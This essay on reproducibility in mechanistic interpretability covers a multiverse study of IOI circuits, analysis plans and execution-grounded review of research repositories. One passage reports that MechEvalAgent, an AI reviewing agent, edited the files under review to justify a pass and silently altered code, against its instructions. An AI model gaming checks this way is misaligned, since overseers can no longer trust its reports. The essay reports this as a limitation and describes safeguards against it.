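The large circuits must also account for about 87% of the "early layers, distributed" claims, because the other two "distributed" claims are too rare to include all the large circuits. A circuit that contains nearly every component is poor evidence about where the behaviour happens. The apparent contradiction between early and late layers therefore comes mostly from comparing circuits that keep almost every component with circuits that keep very few.

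Differences in circuit size also lower the structural overlap. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, but 18% of all pairs combine a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. The index for those pairs cannot exceed 0.001, even if the large circuit contains the small one.

Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) to the interaction between the ablation method and the corrupted prompts. Fixing both might therefore reduce the flip rate much more than fixing either one, but the table above shows only the effect of fixing one choice at a time.

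### Weighing the 73.2%

The flip rate is calculated for two hypothetical analysts who pick at random from the surviving specifications, whereas real analysts mostly use common defaults and look at their results before reporting them. Mahale's smallest circuits answered about 51% of the prompts correctly. If a correct answer means only that the right name outscored the wrong one, that is hardly better than guessing, and a careful analyst would not report such a circuit.

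The surviving specifications are also a skewed sample. The rule discarded 52.3% of the specifications that ran, but the rate depended on the metric. It discarded 77.9% of those that used sufficiency (how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves on its own) and 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (the damage from removing the circuit). Comprehensiveness was meant to account for a quarter of the claims but accounted for 52%.

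Any flip rate depends on the map from circuits to claims. Mahale fixed the map in advance, then tested other boundaries between the size classes, which gave rates from 70% to 77%. The coarsest statement, meant for a person affected by a decision, has only two possible values and still flipped for 39.5% of pairs. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if enough specifications agree on it, with a threshold of 80% in the loosest version of the rule. None of the six types of statement met that threshold, and the highest agreement was 72.9%.

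The discovered circuits do carry information. At equal size, they had a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Without the size control, random circuits look more stable (67.7% compared with 73.2%), because those with 1,000 edges or more touch every component and all lead to the same claim.

Mahale calls the measured rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. This does not follow, because adding options that usually produce the most common claim would lower the rate.

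The study has a single author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 searches and written criteria for success and failure, but had not run it when the August version appeared. For now, the study is good evidence that defensible choices can change the reported explanation of IOI in GPT-2 small, but much weaker evidence about how often practising researchers would contradict each other.

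### Equal accuracy, different errors

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation, which is the most serious objection to Mahale's interpretation. If that holds for IOI, two conflicting claims may describe interchangeable circuits. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. The pairs agreed on 60.3% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

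Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Mahale's kappa was 0.015. From this, Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, but a low kappa is compatible with equal performance. Suppose two circuits each answer 90 of 100 prompts correctly:

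| | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 90 |
| Only one right | 18 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 10 |
| Agreement | 82% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0 | 1 |

In either column, an analyst could replace one circuit with the other and lose no accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found similarly low kappa values. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts. Kappa was near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. They took this as a sign that errors vary from one search to the next, with no consistent pattern by frequency. Much of the conflict is therefore about the word "interchangeable", which can mean that two circuits perform equally well or that they fail on the same prompts.

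Circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands, which is odd. Same-band pairs came from separate draws, each with its own test prompts. If the comparison paired answers to different prompts, kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were. Mahale's prompts also varied by seed, and the preprint does not state whether all circuits were tested on the same set.

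The circuits also differed in quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale ranked edges by gradient-based scores and included circuits that barely performed the task, whose errors would be mostly noise. But poor circuits can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate.

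The two studies also varied different things, which may matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in a copying task but used one method and one ablation for the search. Mahale changed the ablation and the corrupted prompts, which alters what a circuit has to explain. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested circuits on each other's conditions and swapped internal activations, while Mahale compared only right and wrong answers. The result from Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore doesn't establish that Mahale's circuits are equivalent, but kappa alone doesn't refute that result either.

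A direct test would take IOI circuits from many specifications, keep those that preserve at least 90% of the model's accuracy, and score them all on the same held-out prompts under the same ablation. Comparing the circuits' logit differences on each prompt would be more informative than comparing whether their answers are right, because a small change in logit difference can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

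### A multiverse for a small team

Few teams can run 1,320 searches, but a much smaller design can reveal whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice. The plan can be a short text file:

```yaml
claim: at least two of the ten highest-scoring heads copy the remaining name
vary:
  ablation: [template averages, one corrupted prompt]
  corruption: [three new names, names exchanged]
  objective: [logit difference, probability difference]
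  edges_kept: [100, 200]
supported_if: the claim holds in at least 13 of 16 specifications
exclude: circuits that keep under 80% of the model's accuracy
if_excluded: count as not supporting the claim, and report the number
```

This takes eight searches, since the analyst can apply both cutoffs to the same edge scores. Running every combination of ablation and corruption is worth the extra searches because changing one choice at a time would miss an interaction like the one Mahale found. Setting the number of edges in advance keeps circuit size from varying with the other choices. For larger designs, researchers can use META-REP's *Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool* to define the set of analyses and record it before they start.

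If the claim fails in four specifications and all four exchange the names, the team can limit the claim to the other corruption or investigate why the exchange matters. Reporting only that the claim held in 12 out of 16 specifications would hide this pattern, so the report should list the result of every specification.

A team that needs one circuit can combine the runs. In *The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh keeps the edges that appear in more than half of the runs. If the model has two redundant routes and each appears in exactly half of the runs, this rule drops both, so the combined circuit needs its own faithfulness test.

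Analysis plans usually change during a study, and a log of deviations lets readers judge the changes. Mahale's log records the date of each change and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, froze its plan in version control and added dated amendments. It marked each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and never counted an unscoreable prediction as a pass.

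Researchers can follow the plan and still do further analysis. Mahale had predicted that claims would differ more often than the circuits' answers, by at least 10 percentage points. The pooled data supported the prediction with a gap of 33 points, but when circuits of equal size were compared, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported both the planned result and the breakdown by size.

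Even a small deviation belongs in the log. Before their second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues required each model's accuracy to vary by no more than 0.05 between conditions. Pythia-160m's accuracy varied by 0.0548. They kept the model and reported that it had missed the criterion.

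## How a research repository is reviewed

Tests and analysis plans reassure outsiders only if someone other than the authors checks that the code, data and text agree. Peer reviewers rarely do this. Bai and colleagues note that even when authors share their code, reviewers often lack the time or hardware to run it, so they judge the written account. In an execution-grounded review, the reviewer also runs the study's code on its data and compares the output with the paper.

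### Listing the claims and building the environment

The reviewer starts with the paper and lists every claim that depends on code. It's best to do this before opening the repository, because a reviewer who starts with the files can easily overlook a claim that has none. For an invented IOI study, the list might begin like this:

| Claim | Reported value | Expected code | Counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
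| The circuit preserves most of the behaviour | 87% of the logit difference | Evaluation script | 86% to 88% |
| It beats random circuits of the same size | Better than 98 of 100 | Baseline script | At least 96 of 100 |
| Late heads copy the remaining name | 3 of the top 10 heads | Head analysis notebook | At least 2 of 10 |

A claim without code is already a finding. MechEvalAgent, the AI reviewing agent that Bai and colleagues built, examined the repository of a published study on erasing concepts from language models. The paper reported an analysis with probes and tests of resistance to attack, but the repository contained neither the probe-training code nor the attack scripts. (Bai and colleagues accessed it in January 2026, and its contents may have changed since.)

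The reviewer then copies the exact version of the repository used for the paper and installs it in an empty environment, following only the written instructions, because the authors' computers often hold packages and files that nobody recorded.

```bash
git clone "$REPO" review && cd review
git checkout "$COMMIT"                # the version behind the paper
python -m venv ../env && . ../env/bin/activate
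pip install -r requirements.txt
pip freeze > ../installed.txt         # the versions that pip chose
```

Some files fail before any experiment starts. In a repository on how language models track characters' beliefs, Bai and colleagues report a notebook that would not open because the file lacked its closing braces. A Jupyter notebook is a text file in a format called JSON, so a short script can check all of them at once:

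```python
import json, subprocess

listing = subprocess.run(["git", "ls-files", "-z", "*.ipynb"],
                         capture_output=True, text=True, check=True).stdout
for name in filter(None, listing.split("\0")):
    try:
        with open(name, encoding="utf-8") as f:
            cells = json.load(f).get("cells", [])
    except ValueError as error:
        print(name, "is unreadable:", error)
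        continue
    order = [c["execution_count"] for c in cells
             if c["cell_type"] == "code" and c.get("execution_count")]
    if order != sorted(order):
        print(name, "has cells that ran out of order")
```

A reviewer can check the order in which a notebook's code cells ran, because Jupyter stores a number with each cell that records it. If these numbers don't increase down the page, the cells ran out of order, and running them from top to bottom may give different results.

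Missing data and weights are a bigger obstacle to review than broken notebooks. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 repositories that AI research agents had produced in general machine learning. They could not audit 92 of them because 79 lacked a dataset or trained weights, 10 had no source code and 3 had no report.

### Rerunning the code and tracing a number

ReAgent, the auditing system that Shen and colleagues built, labels each rerun result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. For one repository, the report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. ReAgent could run only the final evaluation because the file that should have held the model's weights was actually a web page, so it labelled the result blocked. Labelling it mismatched would have implied that the reported score was wrong, when the evidence showed only that the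 weights file was missing.

The reviewer sets the tolerance for a match before the rerun. MechEvalAgent accepts results within 5% of the reported value, which is simple but doesn't suit every claim. For the IOI circuit's logit difference of 3.10, it allows an error of up to 0.155, a third of the gap between the circuit and the full model.

Next, the reviewer traces the most important number in the paper back to the saved result, then to the line of code that wrote it, and then through the metric to the prompts. In the acronym study that Bai and colleagues checked, this leads to the loop over the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`) that produced a correlation of 0.66 instead of 0.72. The human expert who reviewed the same study reported no problem.

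If each example contributes one data point, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85, so 0.72 is well within the expected error. The mistake was to report an imprecise number without disclosing the sample size. There is no sign that using the first 20 examples favoured the result.

The trace can also show that a study drew the wrong conclusion from a correct calculation. In the IOI replication that claimed strong support from a score of −4.2%, the code had correctly divided the circuit's mean logit difference by the model's. MechEvalAgent passed the replication on following its plan, because the research agent had carried out every step, but failed it because the conclusion did not match the results. Similarly, a study of unanswerable questions claimed that its circuit was important, even though removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as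 much damage as removing random components.

The trace is still necessary when a rerun matches the reported numbers. Shen and colleagues could audit 96 repositories. Of the 33 that reproduced their reported numbers, 8 (24%) had code that departed from the paper, compared with 20 of the other 63 (32%). With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance, so a successful rerun was at best weak evidence that the code did what the paper described. In one repository, the report credited an improvement to one way of adding features, but the evaluation code used another.

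### Checking the splits, the metric and the seed

The reviewer checks whether the discovery and evaluation prompts share sentences, templates or names. Shen and colleagues found leaked test data or labels in 7 of their 96 repositories. Leakage was the second most common fault, after code that departed from the described method (10 repositories).

For the metric, the reviewer first checks quick invariants, such as whether the full circuit reproduces the full model, and then whether the metric fits the claim. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) imagine a study that uses activation patching to find the components that make a model label a patient's description as urgent when it suggests a heart attack. The auditors find the corrupted prompts realistic and the baselines sound, and a small rerun gives similar effects. But the study measured only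 the probability of the urgent label. When the auditors recompute the results with the logit difference between the two labels, several components that had seemed important have no effect or a negative one.

The following invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "routine" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
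| Probability of all other words | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Logit difference between the labels | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The patch doubles the probabilities of both "urgent" and "routine". This makes the model more likely to answer with one of the labels but leaves the logit difference between them unchanged. If these labels were the only possible outputs, the metrics could not disagree in this way, because either probability would determine the logit difference.

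The reviewer then repeats the analysis with several new seeds and, if time allows, resamples the prompts to see how stable the circuit is.

### Writing the findings

A finding should let the authors locate the problem and repeat the check without asking the reviewer. For the invented IOI study, one entry might read:

```yaml
claim: the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference
file: evaluate.py
line: 88
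evidence: the loop reads examples[:20]; all 300 prompts give 79%
to_repeat: python evaluate.py --n 300
severity: changes the number but not the conclusion
```

The severity depends on what happens to the claim. The ratings below apply that rule to the real cases:

| Finding | Consequence for the claim | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| "Strongly supported" despite a score of −4.2% | The evidence contradicts it | High |
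| Removing the circuit does less damage than removing random components | The evidence contradicts it | High |
| No scripts for the probes and attacks | Nobody can check two sets of results | High until the authors add them |
| A notebook with missing braces | Nobody can check one experiment until somebody repairs the file | Medium |
| A correlation from the first 20 examples | The number changes, but the circuits still overlap | Low |

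Precise findings also protect authors from mistaken criticism. In a study of how models represent uncertainty, a human expert objected that the AI researcher had switched to GPT-2 Medium without justification. The code switched models only if the first one failed to load. A reviewer who had to cite a line of code for every finding would probably have noticed this.

### MechEvalAgent's review of 30 studies

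Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tested it on 30 research outputs. An AI research agent produced 20 of them. Ten of these replicated known results, and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten outputs were repositories from human research.

The agent answers yes-or-no checklists in three areas. Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the study reports uncertainty. Reproducibility covers whether each block of code runs and computes what the text describes, and whether a second attempt gives the same results. Generalisability covers whether the findings hold for a new model or a new example, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

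For the second attempt, a fresh agent receives the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares its results with the originals. Bai and colleagues ran every review three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed all three times.

Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. Human experts who used the same checklists identified 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and raised 51 more. It also worked faster:

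| Kind of output | Human expert | MechEvalAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Replication by an AI agent | 1.0 hour | Usually under 30 minutes |
| Open question studied by an AI agent | 2.3 hours | Usually under 30 minutes |
| Human-written repository | 3.35 hours | About an hour |

The figure of over 90% is weak evidence of how many conclusions were wrong, because a study is counted if it fails a single item, and the items vary greatly in importance. One requires every block of code to run without error, although the AI research agent often hit an error and fixed it in the next block. Another penalises repeated code, which need not change any result. On that item, the human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent in only 30 to 40% of cases. Counting any single failure also magnifies the reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly failed 3% of items at random, it would find a failure in 60% of flawless studies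 over ten reproducibility items and three runs.

The 80% coherence failure rate comes mainly from outputs that lacked error bars or significance tests. All 20 outputs by the AI agent and four of the ten human ones lacked them, which is also 80% of the total, so essentially every output with a coherence failure had this one. Missing justification and departures from the plan were much rarer, at 23% each.

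The count of 51 additional problems needs even more caution. Only one expert reviewed each output, so a second might have found many of the problems the first missed. The three experts also co-wrote the study. They rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but people who had not built the system might have been less generous. The count also doesn't match the reported averages of 1.57 additional problems per output for coherence, 2.83 for reproducibility and 0.17 for generalisability, which imply about 137 over 30 outputs.

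Bai and colleagues report agreement of 80.5 to 86.4% between MechEvalAgent and the experts, depending on the kind of output. Because most items pass, two reviewers would often agree by chance. MechEvalAgent passed about 76% of items. If the experts passed the same share, chance alone would produce about 64% agreement, and the observed average of 82% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5, which indicates moderate agreement.

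Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of execution, but a reviewer that passed every item without looking would agree with the experts about 76% of the time, under the same assumption about them. The restricted versions did worse because they marked too many items as failing, especially those on replication and new models, which nobody can settle by reading. The result shows that an agent that can't run code gives poor verdicts on such items, but it doesn't show that the agent notices fewer problems.

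### Files that the reviewer changed

In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It sometimes ran selected functions instead of the whole program, or silently altered code it should have copied exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked changes with version control. They report that stricter instructions nearly solved the problem but still list it as a limitation. The agent also tended to give a pass when the checklist was ambiguous.

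A reviewer who uses an agent should give it a read-only copy of the repository and a separate output folder. Running `git status --porcelain` in the repository afterwards prints nothing if the tracked files are unchanged and there are no new ones. The command doesn't detect altered copies in the output folder, so the reviewer also has to compare any code the agent copied with the original.

### What only the human experts found

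The experts found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. One was in a study of how models handle instructions in several languages. The report gave one neuron's average effect across the whole task as +0.13, but an expert noticed that the figure came from the translation task alone. The code had computed that number, so finding the error required understanding what the sentence meant. Bai and colleagues describe most of the problems that only the experts found as matters of interpretation and scope.

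The experts were also stricter than MechEvalAgent about generalisation. For some studies, it checked only whether early layers played a similar general role in a new model, which the experts considered too little. Generalisation is hard to judge partly because "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Trott distinguishes whether components in two models perform the same function, occupy similar positions, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the weights. A reviewer can't test a claim of generality until the paper specifies which sense it uses.

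### What agents find without running code

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested review by reading alone on a much larger scale, using 1,149 papers from machine learning conferences and 7,553 problems that users had reported on GitHub. AI agents received each paper and a copy of its repository from before any fix, but not the user reports. The agents, which could not run anything, listed the problems they expected.

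The best agent's first ten findings included at least one related to a reported problem for 89.7% of papers from a 2026 conference, and an exact match for 59.7%. The agent exactly matched 25.4% of all reported problems. A run cost $1.26 on average.

A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the 45% agreement that Bai and colleagues measured. In Li and colleagues' test, every repository has at least one known problem and an agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, so it never has to decide that a repository is sound. Bai and colleagues required a verdict on every item.

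An agent reading a research repository most reliably found incorrect setups that raise no error, such as a configuration that differs from the paper's. These made up more than half of the reported problems. The agent had more trouble with crashes late in a run and with code that finishes normally but gives the wrong number, which is usually the main worry in circuit analysis.

The agents repeated a complaint that a fix had already resolved at most 3.5% of the time, but this test covers only one kind of false alarm. Shen and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Their system correctly flagged 23 of the 28 repositories whose code departed from the paper, but its scores imply that it also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones, so about two in five of its warnings were wrong. A general coding agent with the same language model did worse, with 19 correct warnings and 47 false ones. Such findings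 are good leads for a human reviewer, but an editor should not reject a paper because of them.

### Author checklists and replication teams

Machine learning conferences mostly rely on checklists in which authors state, for example, whether the paper reports error bars and whether the code is available. Checklists remind authors of things they might forget and take almost none of reviewers' time. But the answers are only the authors' own claims, and the owners of a repository that lacks two evaluation scripts could honestly answer that their code is public. Li and colleagues mention an alternative, CODECHECK, in which someone other than the authors runs an article's computations during peer review, but note that such efforts depend on scarce expert labour.

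Replication teams work after publication and can spend longer on each paper. According to Lan and colleagues, Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of work in interpretability and AI safety. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a proposal for such a team, has the team first write its own implementation from the paper and compare the results. It then looks for limitations visible in the code but missing from the text, and for badly implemented baselines. This order is useful because starting with the original code would make it easy to copy its mistakes.

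If the results differ, the replication may be at fault. Under the proposal, the team therefore consults the authors, lists everything it tried and, if they still disagree, publishes the authors' comment with its own report. The proposal's author expects most replications to find at most two minor problems.

The team would choose papers by their influence, how much other research depends on them, how fragile they look, how recent they are and what a replication would cost. These are sensible priorities, but choosing fragile papers would make the team's replication failure rate a poor estimate of the field's. The proposal mentions community voting as a possible way to reduce selection bias, though voters may also prefer papers they distrust.

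In the discussion below the proposal, one reader asked for a case in which an early replication would have saved other researchers real effort. The author named a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, whose authors later acknowledged that parts of their first write-up were misleading. The example shows that a published account can mislead, but it is weak evidence that the field needs a dedicated team, because the authors corrected the account themselves. Another reader suggested that AI companies already replicate the methods they adopt. The author doubted this and added that private replications don't help anyone outside the company.

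### A platform for continuous review

Lan and colleagues argue that the field loses much of its checking because the results are too small for a paper. For instance, a researcher retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit differences. This result appeared in a comment on a forum post, where someone replicating the circuit could easily miss it.

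One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post partial results, failed replications and criticisms of single figures, and revise them at any time. Each claim would link to its supporting evidence and assumptions. If any of these proved false, the platform would notify everyone following the claim. For example, researchers who found an error in a patching library could alert people who had built on its results. Pages of proposed guidelines would collect arguments for and against each rule, and contributors would build a public record of their reviews.

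Lan and colleagues' main case concerns small networks trained on group operations, which generalise arithmetic. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, passed peer review but reached contradictory conclusions about how such networks compute their answers. According to Lan and colleagues, a third study then showed that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare.

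The case supports comparing studies more strongly than it supports the platform. Both repositories could have passed every step of the review described above, since the conflict came from the choice of method. An ordinary research paper resolved the conflict. A platform might have led someone to the answer sooner, but Lan and colleagues have not yet tested theirs and acknowledge that it would need active users.

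### Cost, false assurance and early standards

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to Bai and colleagues. Their experts needed 3.35 hours to review a human-written repository, so reviewing every submission once by hand would take about 72,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work. Having an agent read them all, at $1.26 per paper, would cost about $27,000. Rerunning the experiments would cost far more, since computing alone could cost thousands of dollars for even a minimal replication, according to an estimate in the replication proposal. A reasonable compromise is to have agents read every paper and have people rerun the experiments in the papers that others depend on most.

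Another objection is that a passed review creates false confidence. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set minimum requirements and be only one part of judging a study. Bai and colleagues also stress that passing their checks does not guarantee quality. Readers may still treat a pass as a guarantee, so a published review should list what the reviewer ran, what they tried but could not run, and what they did not try. Otherwise, a pass on three of a paper's ten claims could appear to cover all ten.

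Some researchers think it's too early for standards, because interpretability methods change quickly and rigid rules could discourage new ones. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last, that the community could revise the guidelines at any time, and that organising the field will be harder once it has grown. They also argue that practical success doesn't make standards unnecessary, because someone still has to define success.

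Their imagined medical audit shows why the objection has some merit. The auditors reject the study because it used probability instead of the logit difference. This would be a mistake as a general rule, because summed probabilities are the better choice on the Greater-Than task, where many answers are correct. A guideline that requires authors to define their metric and report a second one would have exposed the same problem without prescribing which metric to use.
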